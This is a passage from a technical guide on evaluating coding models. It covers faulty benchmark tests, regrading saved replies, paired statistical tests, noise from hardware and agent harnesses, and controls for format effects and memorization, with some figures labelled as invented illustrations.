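The faults fell into four main groups: tests that were too strict, prompts that omitted requirements, prompts that pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions. The last group raises scores instead of lowering them, which helps explain how the best models reached 80.3% on a benchmark with about 30% broken tasks. At least 10 of those points must come from tasks OpenAI considers broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can recalculate a score with the broken tasks removed.

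Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for overly strict tests. They gave both models the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They counted a task as over-specified only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the over-specified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

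The 30 best systems on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might be harder, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the tests were wrong. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the disputed requirements and regraded 2,186 failed solutions. After the change, 61% of them passed.

Loosening any test lets more solutions pass, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. After this, 29% of 417 failed solutions passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and those the researchers inspected usually fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The gap between this 29% and the 61% for flagged tests is good evidence that strict tests had rejected many correct solutions, but some of the 61% are probably wrong too.

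One task shows problems with both the original test and the loosened one. A bug report requested that the program pylint store its data according to a standard that puts such files in `~/.local/share`. The original hidden test instead required the folder for temporary cache files, and none of the 30 systems passed. All 30 passed the loosened test, but it would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a location the bug report gives no reason to use.

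If all the newly accepted solutions counted, each system would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 systems would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit.

If an over-strict test rejects every program in both versions of a task, it makes the effect of the format change look smaller. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are impossible to pass, and a new format lowers the score on the other 70 from 80% to 70%. The total score falls from 56% to 49%, so a 10-point drop looks like a 7-point drop.

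A test can also be too strict in only one version. Suppose the average-speed task originally returns a plain number, and the variant asks for "a record with the average speed". If the tests require the field name `average_speed_kmh`, a program that names the field `speed` fails, even though it does what the prompt asked. The score can then drop because the model had to guess the field name, which can look as if the new format lowered its ability.

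### Regrading the saved replies

An evaluator can check for most of these faults without calling the model again if the harness saved every raw reply, not just the extracted code. It should also save the prompts, the settings and the exact model version. When Fetanat generated new answers from two trained models in his study, the share with invalid Python rose from under 1% to over 60%, and he couldn't find out why because the records of the original setup were incomplete.

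The first check is to regrade the replies to both versions of the benchmark under several extraction rules. These scores are invented:

| Extraction rule | Original format | Nested records | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last block | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| First block | 81% | 80% | 1 point |
| Longest valid block | 82% | 81% | 1 point |

Here the harness used the last block, and most of the drop disappears under the other two rules. If the score had dropped by about 6 points under all three rules, extraction would be an unlikely cause.

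Next, the evaluator sorts the failures by type and compares the counts for the two formats. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), for example, records whether a program gave a wrong answer, failed to compile, crashed or exceeded a limit. A slightly finer division helps to locate faults in the harness:

| Type of failure | What may be wrong with the grading |
|---|---|
| No code found | The extraction rule doesn't fit the reply |
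| Invalid code | The extractor cut off part of the program, kept some prose or lost the line breaks |
| Error before the first test | An import is missing, or the tests use a name the prompt never gave |
| Error during a test | The test data don't match the described format, or a library is missing |
| Wrong output | The stored answer is wrong, or the comparison is too strict |
| Out of time or memory | The limit is too tight, or the machine was busy |

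The model can cause any of the failures in the table. In Fetanat's study, 98.6% of one model's invalid answers had an unmatched closing bracket, which is a mistake in the code itself. The type of failure only indicates where to look, and the raw reply shows whether the code was broken before extraction.

The evaluator should then read a random sample of flips, in both directions, with the two replies side by side. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of safety tests, describes an error that only this kind of reading revealed. When the harness couldn't find a multiple-choice answer in the usual place, it took a capital letter standing alone as the answer, which in long replies was often the word "I".

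For each flip from pass to fail, the evaluator should check whether the program does what the prompt says, not whether it resembles the reference solution. *TestJack* (2026) includes the same rule in its auditing instructions. Flips from fail to pass need the same scrutiny, because a weak test may have accepted a wrong program. If none of 20 sampled flips turns out to be a grading artefact, as many as 14% of all the flips still could be.

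The last check runs the grader on programs that the evaluator knows to be correct or incorrect. For the average-speed task, one correct program could use a loop, another the `sum` function, and a third a helper function and an import. The grader should pass all of these and fail a few programs with deliberate mistakes, such as one that ignores the miles. To test the extractor too, the evaluator can place each correct program inside a made-up reply, with an explanation before it, an example after it or no code block around it.

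*Broken on Arrival* (2026), which looked for defective copies of models in public collections, similarly ran copies known to work through the same harness as the suspect ones, so that a fault in the harness would show up in both. The study found a scoring fault in one HumanEval task, but correcting it changed none of the verdicts on the suspect models.

After fixing a fault in the grader, the evaluator has to regrade every reply in both formats. Regrading only the failures in the new format would raise that format's score while leaving the original format's score affected by the same fault. Telling the model in the prompt how the harness will extract its code can prevent some of these faults. According to Rabbi and colleagues, GPT-4o mixed prose into its code in fewer than 1% of replies when the prompt asked for code alone. But this instruction changes the prompt, so the evaluator has to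 add it to both formats and generate all the replies again.

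## Deciding whether the difference is larger than chance

Even with a sound grader, a lower score may be due to chance, since running the same benchmark again usually gives a slightly different score. To judge whether a drop is larger than chance would explain, an evaluator needs each task's result in both formats, not just the two totals.

### A six-point drop on 200 tasks

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 200 tasks in the original format and one for each task in a variant with nested records. It passes 160 tasks in the original and 148 in the variant:

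| | Passes variant | Fails variant |
|---|---|---|
| Passes original | 140 | 20 |
| Fails original | 8 | 32 |

The score falls from 80% to 74%. This 6-point drop comes entirely from the 28 flips, since (20 − 8) / 200 = 0.06.

To see how precise this figure is, give each task a difference d, which is 1 if the variant lost the task, −1 if it gained it, and 0 if nothing changed. The average of d is 0.06, and its variance is the average of d² minus the square of the average:

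28/200 − 0.06² = 0.1364

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average, is √(0.1364 / 200), or about 0.026. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 5.1 points, so the data are consistent with a true drop of 0.9 to 11.1 points.

The exact McNemar test looks only at the direction of the flips. If the format makes no difference, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 28 tosses split 20 to 8 or more unevenly:

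```
from math import comb
2 * sum(comb(28, k) for k in range(9)) / 2**28    # 0.036
```

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

An evaluator who had only the two totals would have to treat them as scores on two separate groups of 200 tasks. The standard error would then be

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) = 0.042

and the interval would be plus or minus 8.2 points, from −2.2 to 14.2. It includes zero, so the effect would have gone unnoticed. This interval is too wide because it allows for one group having easier tasks than the other, which can't happen when both groups are the same tasks.

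The same totals can come from very different flips:

| Tasks lost | Tasks gained | Drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 6 points | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 points | 0.036 |
| 40 | 28 | 6 points | 0.18 |

A study that publishes only average scores therefore leaves its readers unable to check whether a small drop is real.

### Running the original twice

The McNemar test already allows for random sampling. If a task has a 70% chance of passing in either format, it is as likely to flip from pass to fail as from fail to pass. But the test can't show which flips the format caused, and it assumes that nothing else changed between the two runs. Running the original format again helps with both problems.

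Suppose the second run passes 159 tasks, with 9 lost and 8 gained. Sampling alone then accounts for 17 flips, compared with 28 between the formats. More than half of those 28 flips would probably have happened without the format change, so an evaluator who looks for the reason a particular task was lost may well be trying to explain random variation.

If the second run had instead lost 14 tasks and gained 4, the p-value for two supposedly identical runs would be 0.03. Something other than sampling may have changed, such as the model version or the load on the machine. The evaluator should check for such a change before attributing a score difference to the format.

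The share of flips between identical runs also shows how much scores vary. Here it is 17/200, or 0.085, which is approximately the variance of d between two such runs. Their scores will usually differ by less than 1.96 × √(0.085 / 200), or about 4 points.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models, each with two sets of surrounding software, and ran every setup ten times. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, did not remove the variation. For Qwen3-32B, they found more variation at temperature zero (1.2%) than at 0.6 (0.7%).

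### Several programs per task, several variants per task

Drawing several programs per task makes the comparison more precise, up to a point. In the example, the variance of 0.136 has two parts. Sampling accounts for about 0.085, according to the rerun, and the other 0.051 arises because the format affects some tasks more than others. With k programs per task in each format, only the first part shrinks, to 0.085 / k:

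| Programs per task and format | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.1 points |
| 3 | ±3.9 points |
| 10 | ±3.4 points |
| Unlimited | ±3.1 points |

A claim about coding tasks in general can become more precise than this only with more tasks.

With ten programs for each of 200 tasks, the evaluator should average the results for each task in each format, take the difference between the two formats, and calculate the interval from the 200 differences. Treating the programs as 2,000 independent tasks would give an interval of plus or minus 1.6 points, less than half the correct width.

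Variants made from the same task can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 200 tasks are 20 problems, each with ten sets of numbers. The 20 lost tasks could then be all ten versions of two problems, and the evidence for a drop would be far weaker than a p-value of 0.036 suggests. One remedy is to average over all versions of each problem and compare the 20 averages between formats. Another is the bootstrap, which draws whole problems at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measures how much the result varies.

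Even a large effect can lose statistical significance when related tasks are grouped together. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested software that shortens old command outputs when a coding agent is running out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the number solved rose from 43 to 72 (p < 0.0001). But many of these tasks come from the same code repositories. When Lewis grouped the results by repository and corrected for making six such tests, the rise was no longer significant, although a similar rise on SWE-Bench Pro remained significant. The repository test is demanding because it counts only the direction of the change in each repository, not its size.

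### Many variants and nearly solved benchmarks

An evaluator who tests ten harmless variants has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" effect, if the tests are independent. Holm's method corrects for this. Suppose five variants give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.036, 0.20 and 0.60. The method multiplies the smallest by 5, the next by 4 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. The products are 0.020, 0.048 and 0.108, so only the first two effects count as significant. The nested-records variant, with a p-value of 0.036, would have needed no correction if the evaluator had chosen it in advance as the only variant to test.

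Nearly solved benchmarks such as HumanEval can hide real effects, because they leave little room for gains and small drops are hard to distinguish from chance. If five tasks change from pass to fail and none change from fail to pass, the p-value is 0.063. A significant result therefore requires at least six tasks to change, even when all of them change in the same direction.

Scores on easy tasks can also stay almost the same when a format change makes failure much more likely. If the chance of failure on a task rises from 0.1% to 1%, the model is ten times as likely to fail but still passes 99 times in 100. A steady score of 98% is therefore weak evidence that a new format has little effect on the model, and harder tasks would be a better test.

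### Comparing two models' drops

Suppose model A is the one in the example, with a drop of 6 points and a p-value of 0.036. On the same tasks, model B loses 18 and gains 10, a drop of 4 points with a p-value of 0.18. These two p-values are not enough to conclude that A is sensitive to the format and B is not.

However, the two drops differ by 2 points. B's drop has a 95% interval of plus or minus 5.2 points. If the chance errors in the two drops are independent, the interval for the difference is √(5.1² + 5.2²), or plus or minus 7.3 points. The data are therefore consistent with A being either much more or much less sensitive than B.

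Because both models attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can make a better comparison by subtracting B's d from A's d for each task and calculating the interval from these 200 differences. The interval will be narrower if the format tends to lower both models' scores on the same tasks.

The models' starting scores also matter. A 6-point drop from 96% to 90% multiplies a model's failures by 2.5, but one from 60% to 54% multiplies them by only 1.15. Which model seems more sensitive to format can therefore depend on whether the evaluator compares point drops or failure ratios, so it is best to choose the measure before seeing the results.

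### The GSM-Symbolic drop under re-examination

The best-known result of this kind comes from school mathematics. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and making 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models and reported that scores consistently dropped on the new versions, which they took as a sign that the models' logical reasoning is limited.

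Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. The 5,000 new versions look like a lot of data, but they come from only 100 questions, and the original score rests on a single answer to each. The new analysis therefore gives every question its own difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + b × v

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, aᵢ describes how easy question i is for the model, v is 0 for the original and 1 for a new version, and b is the effect of using a new version. To estimate how uncertain b is, the researchers resampled the questions 2,000 times, keeping all versions of each question together.

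The effect was significant for 8 of the 20 models. After Holm's correction for testing 20 models, it was significant for only one, phi-2. These are five of the results:

| Model | Original questions | New versions | p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.43 |
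| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.0% | 69.9% | 0.078 | 0.86 |
| gemma-7b | 48.0% | 47.7% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers, although the original paper had found no significant increase. When they added the size of the numbers to the analysis, the effect remained significant for four of the eight models. After correction, it was again significant only for phi-2.

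Some of the drops also disappeared when the models could write code. When asked for a Python function, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the new versions, which suggests that it had struggled mainly with arithmetic. As with unit conversions, a drop on questions that a model answers in text may be weak evidence about the programs it writes.

The re-examination doesn't show that most models were unaffected. Llama 3 8B Instruct's 7-point drop wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment can easily miss drops of that size. The largest model, gemma-2-27b-it, had the same result on every version of 56 of the 100 questions, so only the other 44 could show an effect. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points.

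Every model answered the same 100 original questions, so the 19 drops aren't independent evidence. If those questions happen to have easier numbers than the new versions, all the models will do better on them. There is probably a modest average drop on these questions, but its cause is uncertain, and it can't support a general conclusion about reasoning. The re-examination also covers only small, older models, and some of its scores differ from the published ones by more than 20 points.

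### Noise from the hardware and the setup

Results can vary even without random word choice. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature zero in 12 setups. These covered every combination of two types of graphics card, two numbers of cards and three batch sizes (how many prompts the hardware processes together). In theory, each model should have given the same answers in all 12.

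A model can answer the same prompt differently in different setups. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the setup affects the order of the additions. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first setup, but in the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model therefore continued with a different word, and the rest of its answer diverged.

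The standard deviation of the score across the 12 setups was between 0.8 and 2.3 points on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and below 0.4 points with FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. It reached 9 points with BF16 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 competition maths problems. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several runs with random sampling, or using FP32 for a single run at temperature zero. Someone comparing two input formats should also run both on the same hardware with the same batch size.

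The machine that runs the generated code can also affect scores, especially for agents, which work by running commands and reading the results. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that scores on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources (p < 0.01). ZenML's summary of the study, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports that providing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, while providing more than that helped agents solve additional tasks. The benchmark's makers later revised 28 tasks, and Terminal-Bench (2026) lists resource mismatches among the faults whose repair raised pass rates most.

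Nested records take more memory than a plain list, so changing the format can push a program over its memory limit. Both formats need the same limits, set high enough that a correct program doesn't run out of memory.

Infrastructure problems can also prevent some tasks from being run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its models o3 and o4-mini. If different tasks are missing in the two formats, the comparison should include only tasks with a result in both.

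In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) tested whether a detailed specification helps models translate database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. To measure noise, they repeated the experiment three times on 25 pieces of code. They caught a mistake in their first estimate, which compared all 25 pieces in one run with only the 12 that had finished in another. This mismatch inflated the apparent noise to 35 points.

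The noise was large even though each of the three repeats used the same 25 pieces. The researchers measured how much the specification changed the rate at which the models agreed on design decisions. That change typically varied by 14.4 points across the repeats, and for one decision it went from +23.3 to −9.3. The researchers had assumed an uncertainty of about 5 points.

They then withdrew every claim whose effect was smaller than the variation in the same measure:

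| Measure | Effect of the specification | Variation over three repeats | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on parameter modes | +11.3 | 32.7 | Withdrawn |
| Agreement on return values | +18.7 | 20.3 | Withdrawn |
| Agreement on the kind of routine | +17.4 | 12.3 | Kept |
| Code that loads without errors | +25 | about 13 | Kept |

This rule is rough and may be too strict, because the effects come from 75 pieces of code and the variation from only 25. The researchers estimate that noise shrinks with the square root of the number of pieces, so the 20.3 points for return values would be about 12 on the full set, well below the effect of 18.7. Three repeats are also too few to measure variation well.

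### Changing the software around an agent

The software that gives an agent its instructions and tools, and decides what stays in its context window, is also known as a harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether changing this agent harness alters more results than simply running the same one again. They ran seven models in three agent harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on SWE-bench Verified, with the same tests throughout. On the 45 hardest tasks, the typical share of flips between two runs was:

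| What changed | Tasks that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The agent harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

A single pair of runs could still be misleading. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 other tasks, its scores in the three agent harnesses differed by at most 0.2 points. When they repeated the test, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a significant difference even after Holm's correction (p = 0.024). Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

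Equal numbers of flips don't rule out a real effect, because the flips may all go the same way. On the 45 hard tasks, the same model passed 27 in each run with OpenCode but 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent, a gap of 14 points. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two. One likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't let a model continue a reply that has hit the length limit. Replies hit the limit in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed.

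Liu and Han also tested whether the gaps between agent harnesses differed from model to model, which is the same question as whether two models' drops differ. The gaps did differ in both comparisons with OpenCode on the larger set (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001), but the evidence was weaker for Claude Code against mini-SWE-agent (p = 0.06).

Other studies report larger effects. Lewis's 29 extra solved tasks are evidence that agent harnesses matter, although the result weakened after grouping. But that experiment gave the model a context window of only 20,480 tokens, and with 262,144 tokens the two versions of the software solved similar numbers of tasks. Liu and Han also cite a comparison of five agent harnesses on one model, with scores up to 27.4 points apart. One of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so a low score can result from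 a poor connection rather than a poor harness.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three agent harnesses on 50 tasks, once each. The same model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and the 95% interval for the largest gap ran from 0 to 18 points. They also cite a published case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. Without a rerun, nobody can tell how much of such a gap is noise. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true 13-point difference only about half the time, and that detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time takes about 445 tasks.

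Large effects seem to come from specific problems, such as a full context window or a truncated reply, and changing the input format can cause the same problems by making the data longer. Liu and Han mention a study by Mahmud and colleagues in which the model most robust to meaning-preserving rewrites of a task differed between two agent harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. An evaluator who ranks agents by format sensitivity should therefore repeat the comparison in a second harness.

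## Finding the cause of a real drop

If a format variant still scores lower after the evaluator has regraded every reply and ruled out chance, the drop is real. It can have several causes, so the evaluator removes one possible cause at a time and checks whether the score recovers.

| Control | What it can show |
|---|---|
| State the format in full | A recovery means the model had been guessing the format |
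| Supply the conversion factor | A recovery means the model didn't know the factor precisely enough |
| Supply a function that turns the new input into the old | A recovery means the model had trouble reading or converting the data |
| Rewrite the original prompt at the variant's length, with no change of format | An equal drop means the format isn't the cause |
| Use unpublished tasks in both formats | A much smaller drop suggests the model remembered the published tasks |
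| Let the model run code and look at the data | A recovery means the model can find and fix its own mistakes |

### Running the controls

A full description of the format gives the field names and types, the units of each input and of the answer, and how to treat empty or missing values. If adding it to the prompt restores the score, the earlier prompt caused the drop. That probably explains many of the small models that did better when García-Carrasco and colleagues gave them a summary of their input files.

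The function for the third control is the decoder that the evaluator already used to build the variant's tests. For the average-speed task in miles, the prompt would include this decoder under a clear name such as `to_km`, so that the model can call it and then solve the original task. The harness has to load the decoder together with the model's code, or correct programs that call it will stop with an error.

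Each kind of help should also go into the original prompt, where `to_km` would return the trips unchanged. Extra text can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the format, for example by showing the model a sample of well-written code. If the helper function raises the original score from 80% to 83%, a variant that scores 78% with the same function should be compared with the 83%, which makes the gap 5 points rather than 2.

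*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to separate finding an algorithm from coding it. Each of 19 models wrote one program for each of 83 contest problems. When the prompt also contained an expert's explanation of the solution, average pass@1 rose from 23.2% to 37.7%. Most attempts still failed even though the models no longer had to find the algorithm, so much of the difficulty lay in writing the code.

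In another condition, each model wrote its own plan before the program. The average stayed at 23.1%, which suggests that the models had gained from the content of the expert's plan rather than from simply having a plan. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, scoring 28.9% without a plan, 43.4% with the expert's and 45.8% with its own. Writing a plan helped this model at least as much as receiving the expert's, so its higher score with the expert's plan is weak evidence that it couldn't find the algorithms itself.

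### From 80% to 66% and most of the way back

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 80% of a set of tasks when the distances are in kilometres. When the distances are in miles but the answers are still in metric units, it solves 66% after regrading.

| Version | Pass@1 | Recovered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in kilometres | 80% | – |
| Miles | 66% | 0 of 14 points |
| Miles, factor stated | 70% | 4 of 14 points |
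| Miles, converter supplied | 78% | 12 of 14 points |

Stating the conversion factor recovers 4 points. Some programs had probably used a rough value such as 1.6, which fails the tests. But stating the factor also indicates that a conversion is needed, so some of the 4 points may come from programs that had not converted the units at all. Adding only the sentence "Distances are in miles; return km/h" would show how many of those points come from mentioning the conversion alone.

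Supplying the converter recovers another 8 points. The model failed these tasks even though it had the right conversion factor, perhaps because it divided by the factor instead of multiplying or converted the same distance twice. It solves them when given the converter, so it can do the rest of the computation.

The last 2 points could come from the longer prompt, from programs that call the converter and then convert again, or from chance. The 4-point step could also come from chance. It is a net gain of 8 tasks out of 200, and the p-value is 0.008 if 8 tasks recovered and none got worse, but 0.12 if 14 recovered and 6 got worse.

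The share of the drop attributed to each cause depends on the order of the steps. With the factor stated first, 29% of the drop (4 of 14 points) seems to come from not knowing the factor and 57% from faulty conversion code. But the converter contains the factor, so if an evaluator supplied the converter first, the score would rise from 66% to 78%, and stating the factor afterwards would probably add nothing. It would then seem that not knowing the factor caused none of the drop.

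Order can matter even when neither kind of help contains the other, because some programs have two faults. Suppose the evaluator tests the factor and a full statement of the units separately and together:

| | Factor not stated | Factor stated |
|---|---|---|
| Units not spelled out | 66% | 70% |
| Units spelled out | 67% | 75% |

Giving the factor raises the score by 4 points by itself and by 8 points once the units are clear. A program that returns miles per hour and also uses 1.6 fails until both faults are fixed, so the gain is credited to whichever help is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives 6 points for the factor and 3 for the units. These averages add up to the full 9 points, but they are only a convention for dividing the gain, and the four scores are more informative.

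Testing every combination soon requires many runs, since five kinds of help make 32 versions. It takes fewer runs to add the help in an order fixed in advance, starting with the kind that gives away the least, and to test only the two kinds with the largest effects in both orders.

### Memory as a rival explanation

Memorization could also explain why the score recovers when the model is given the converter. If the original task was in the training data, the model may be reproducing a memorized program, which fails when the distances are in miles. Given `to_km`, the model can convert the trips and apply the same program to the result. The score then recovers just as it would for a model that could solve the task without memorization and had trouble only with the units.

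In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) trained small models on leaked benchmark tasks to show what strong contamination looks like. They then tested the models on the same tasks and on versions that put the same problem in a new story. One version presented splitting a string into words as a task for a recommendation system that processes social media posts. The table shows the chance that at least one of three programs passes.

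| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on leaked tasks | 82% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on leaked tasks | 88% | 24% |

A fall from 82% to 13% is hard to explain in any other way, but smaller drops are ambiguous. Six models without this extra training lost between 4 and 11 points on the rewritten tasks. Some of them may have seen the originals too, but the rewriting could also have lowered their scores. In a manual check, about 5% of the rewritten tasks were inconsistent with the originals, and some others contained so much extra detail that they could confuse a reader.

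In a 2025 study first titled *Memorize or Generalize?*, Zhang and colleagues altered MBPP+ and BigCodeBench tasks and found that changing the logic lowered scores far more than rewording did. They tried to measure memorization more directly by checking whether the models' answers to the altered tasks resembled the old solutions. Their index multiplies this similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the fraction of the original score that the model lost. For Llama 4 Maverick, the index is 0.24 × 0.40, or about 0.09, on BigCodeBench and 0.27 × 0.03, or about 0.01, on MBPP+. The similarity is much the same on both benchmarks, so nearly all of the difference in the index comes from the drop in score, which the index was supposed to help explain.

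Similarity is also hard to interpret, because a correct answer to an altered task should resemble the old solution when only one piece of logic has changed. The main index averages similarity over all answers, including correct ones. A second version counts only cases where the model solved the original task and failed the altered one.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a model can have a high index without having memorised the test tasks. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on the solutions to some BigCodeBench tasks and tested it on others. Its score on the original test tasks rose slightly, from 25.9% to 27.6%, but the index rose from 0.07 to 0.18. The extra training didn't include solutions to the test tasks, so the model more likely learned habits that fitted the original tasks better than the altered ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the index a measure of behaviour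 and say that it doesn't establish whether a task was in the training data.

A drop on a format variant can look like contamination even if the model never saw the benchmark. For example, its training data may contain far more code that takes kilometres than code that takes miles, and the model would then do worse on a variant in miles. A variant that is harder or badly written can also cause such a drop.

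Failed programs are sometimes better evidence of the cause of a drop than the scores are. If the prompt mentions only `distance_miles` but the program reads `distance_km`, the model may be recalling the published version of the task. It could also have guessed `distance_km`, because the name is obvious. Guessing would be a much less likely explanation if the program used an unusual field name from the published version.

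It also helps to know whether the drop is larger on tasks that are familiar to the model. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, had seven models repair bugs in public Java programs and in rewritten versions that behaved the same way. They measured familiarity by negative log-likelihood, which is low when a text is easy for the model to predict. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, reports that all seven models did worse on the rewritten programs, with drops ranging from 4.1% for GPT-4o to 16.0% for Llama 3.1, and that the drop correlated strongly with familiarity. This correlation is better evidence of memorization than a drop alone, although simple, conventional code can also be easy to predict without having been memorized.

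### Dates and unpublished tasks

Another common test for contamination compares problems from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. If the model does worse on the later problems, it may have seen the earlier ones. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) checked how well this test works when the problems are reworded. They took 400 LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and March 2024 and had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite the descriptions so that the same solutions still worked.

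GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on problems from after their cutoffs when given the original descriptions, but this decline was no longer clear with the rewritten ones. Rewriting did not change the algorithms, so the decline should have remained if later contest problems were simply harder. The models could instead have recognised the older texts, or o4-mini's rewriting could have made the later problems easier to understand.

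A model may be contaminated even if its score doesn't drop. The researchers also tested this with OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. They picked 40 scientific papers from those data and wrote two questions about each, one by blanking out words in the abstract and one by having a model compose a new problem. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the composed ones. OLMo 2 was trained on all 40 papers, so new wording can make the connection to the training data harder to detect without removing it.

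For a format variant, the best control is a set of tasks that have never been public, in both formats. The figures below are again invented, and the last two rows are alternative outcomes:

| Tasks | Kilometres | Miles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| Unpublished, outcome A | 72% | 59% | 13 points |
| Unpublished, outcome B | 67% | 65% | 2 points |

In outcome A, memory may have raised the published score, but it doesn't explain the drop, because using miles lowers the model's score nearly as much on tasks it can't have seen. In outcome B, most of the original drop probably came from losing an advantage the model had only on the familiar version. The lower starting score in both outcomes is weak evidence by itself, since the new tasks may be harder.

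The same people should write the unpublished tasks in the same style as the published ones. Otherwise, as *Test of Time* warns, the comparison will not separate the effect of memorization from the effect of wording. If a model rewrites one set, the same model should rewrite the other. The evaluator must also ensure that the tested model's provider doesn't keep the prompts for training, because the tasks are useful as a control only while they stay private.

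### When the model can run its code

In all the controls so far, the model writes a program without running it. A coding agent can run its code on some data first, as a programmer would. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that letting small models open the files and run code helped them more than a written summary did.

How much this helps with a new format should depend on the kind of mistake. A program that expects a list and receives nested records crashes, and the agent sees the error message. A program that doesn't convert miles returns 50 km/h, which looks fine unless the agent has a worked example to compare it with. It is therefore worth testing worked examples, access to the data and permission to run code separately. The hidden tests have to stay hidden in every version, and the agent needs the same tools when it works with the original format.

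There seems to be no controlled study of agents with altered input data. The nearest evidence comes from changes to the existing code that an agent has to work on. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Drăgoi tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 25 tasks from two Java projects. Each task had an original version and three changed versions that behaved the same, and each agent attempted every version ten times. The table shows the average change in score from the original, in percentage points. Each row also includes the code changes from the rows above it.

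| Change to the code | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| About 900 names replaced per task | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Loops and conditions also rewritten | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Methods also reordered | +2.1 | +0.1 |

None of these differences was significant. That alone doesn't show that the changes had no effect, because scores typically varied by 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex across ten runs of the same version. Drăgoi therefore also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than 2.5 points for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. The test was inconclusive for the other tasks.

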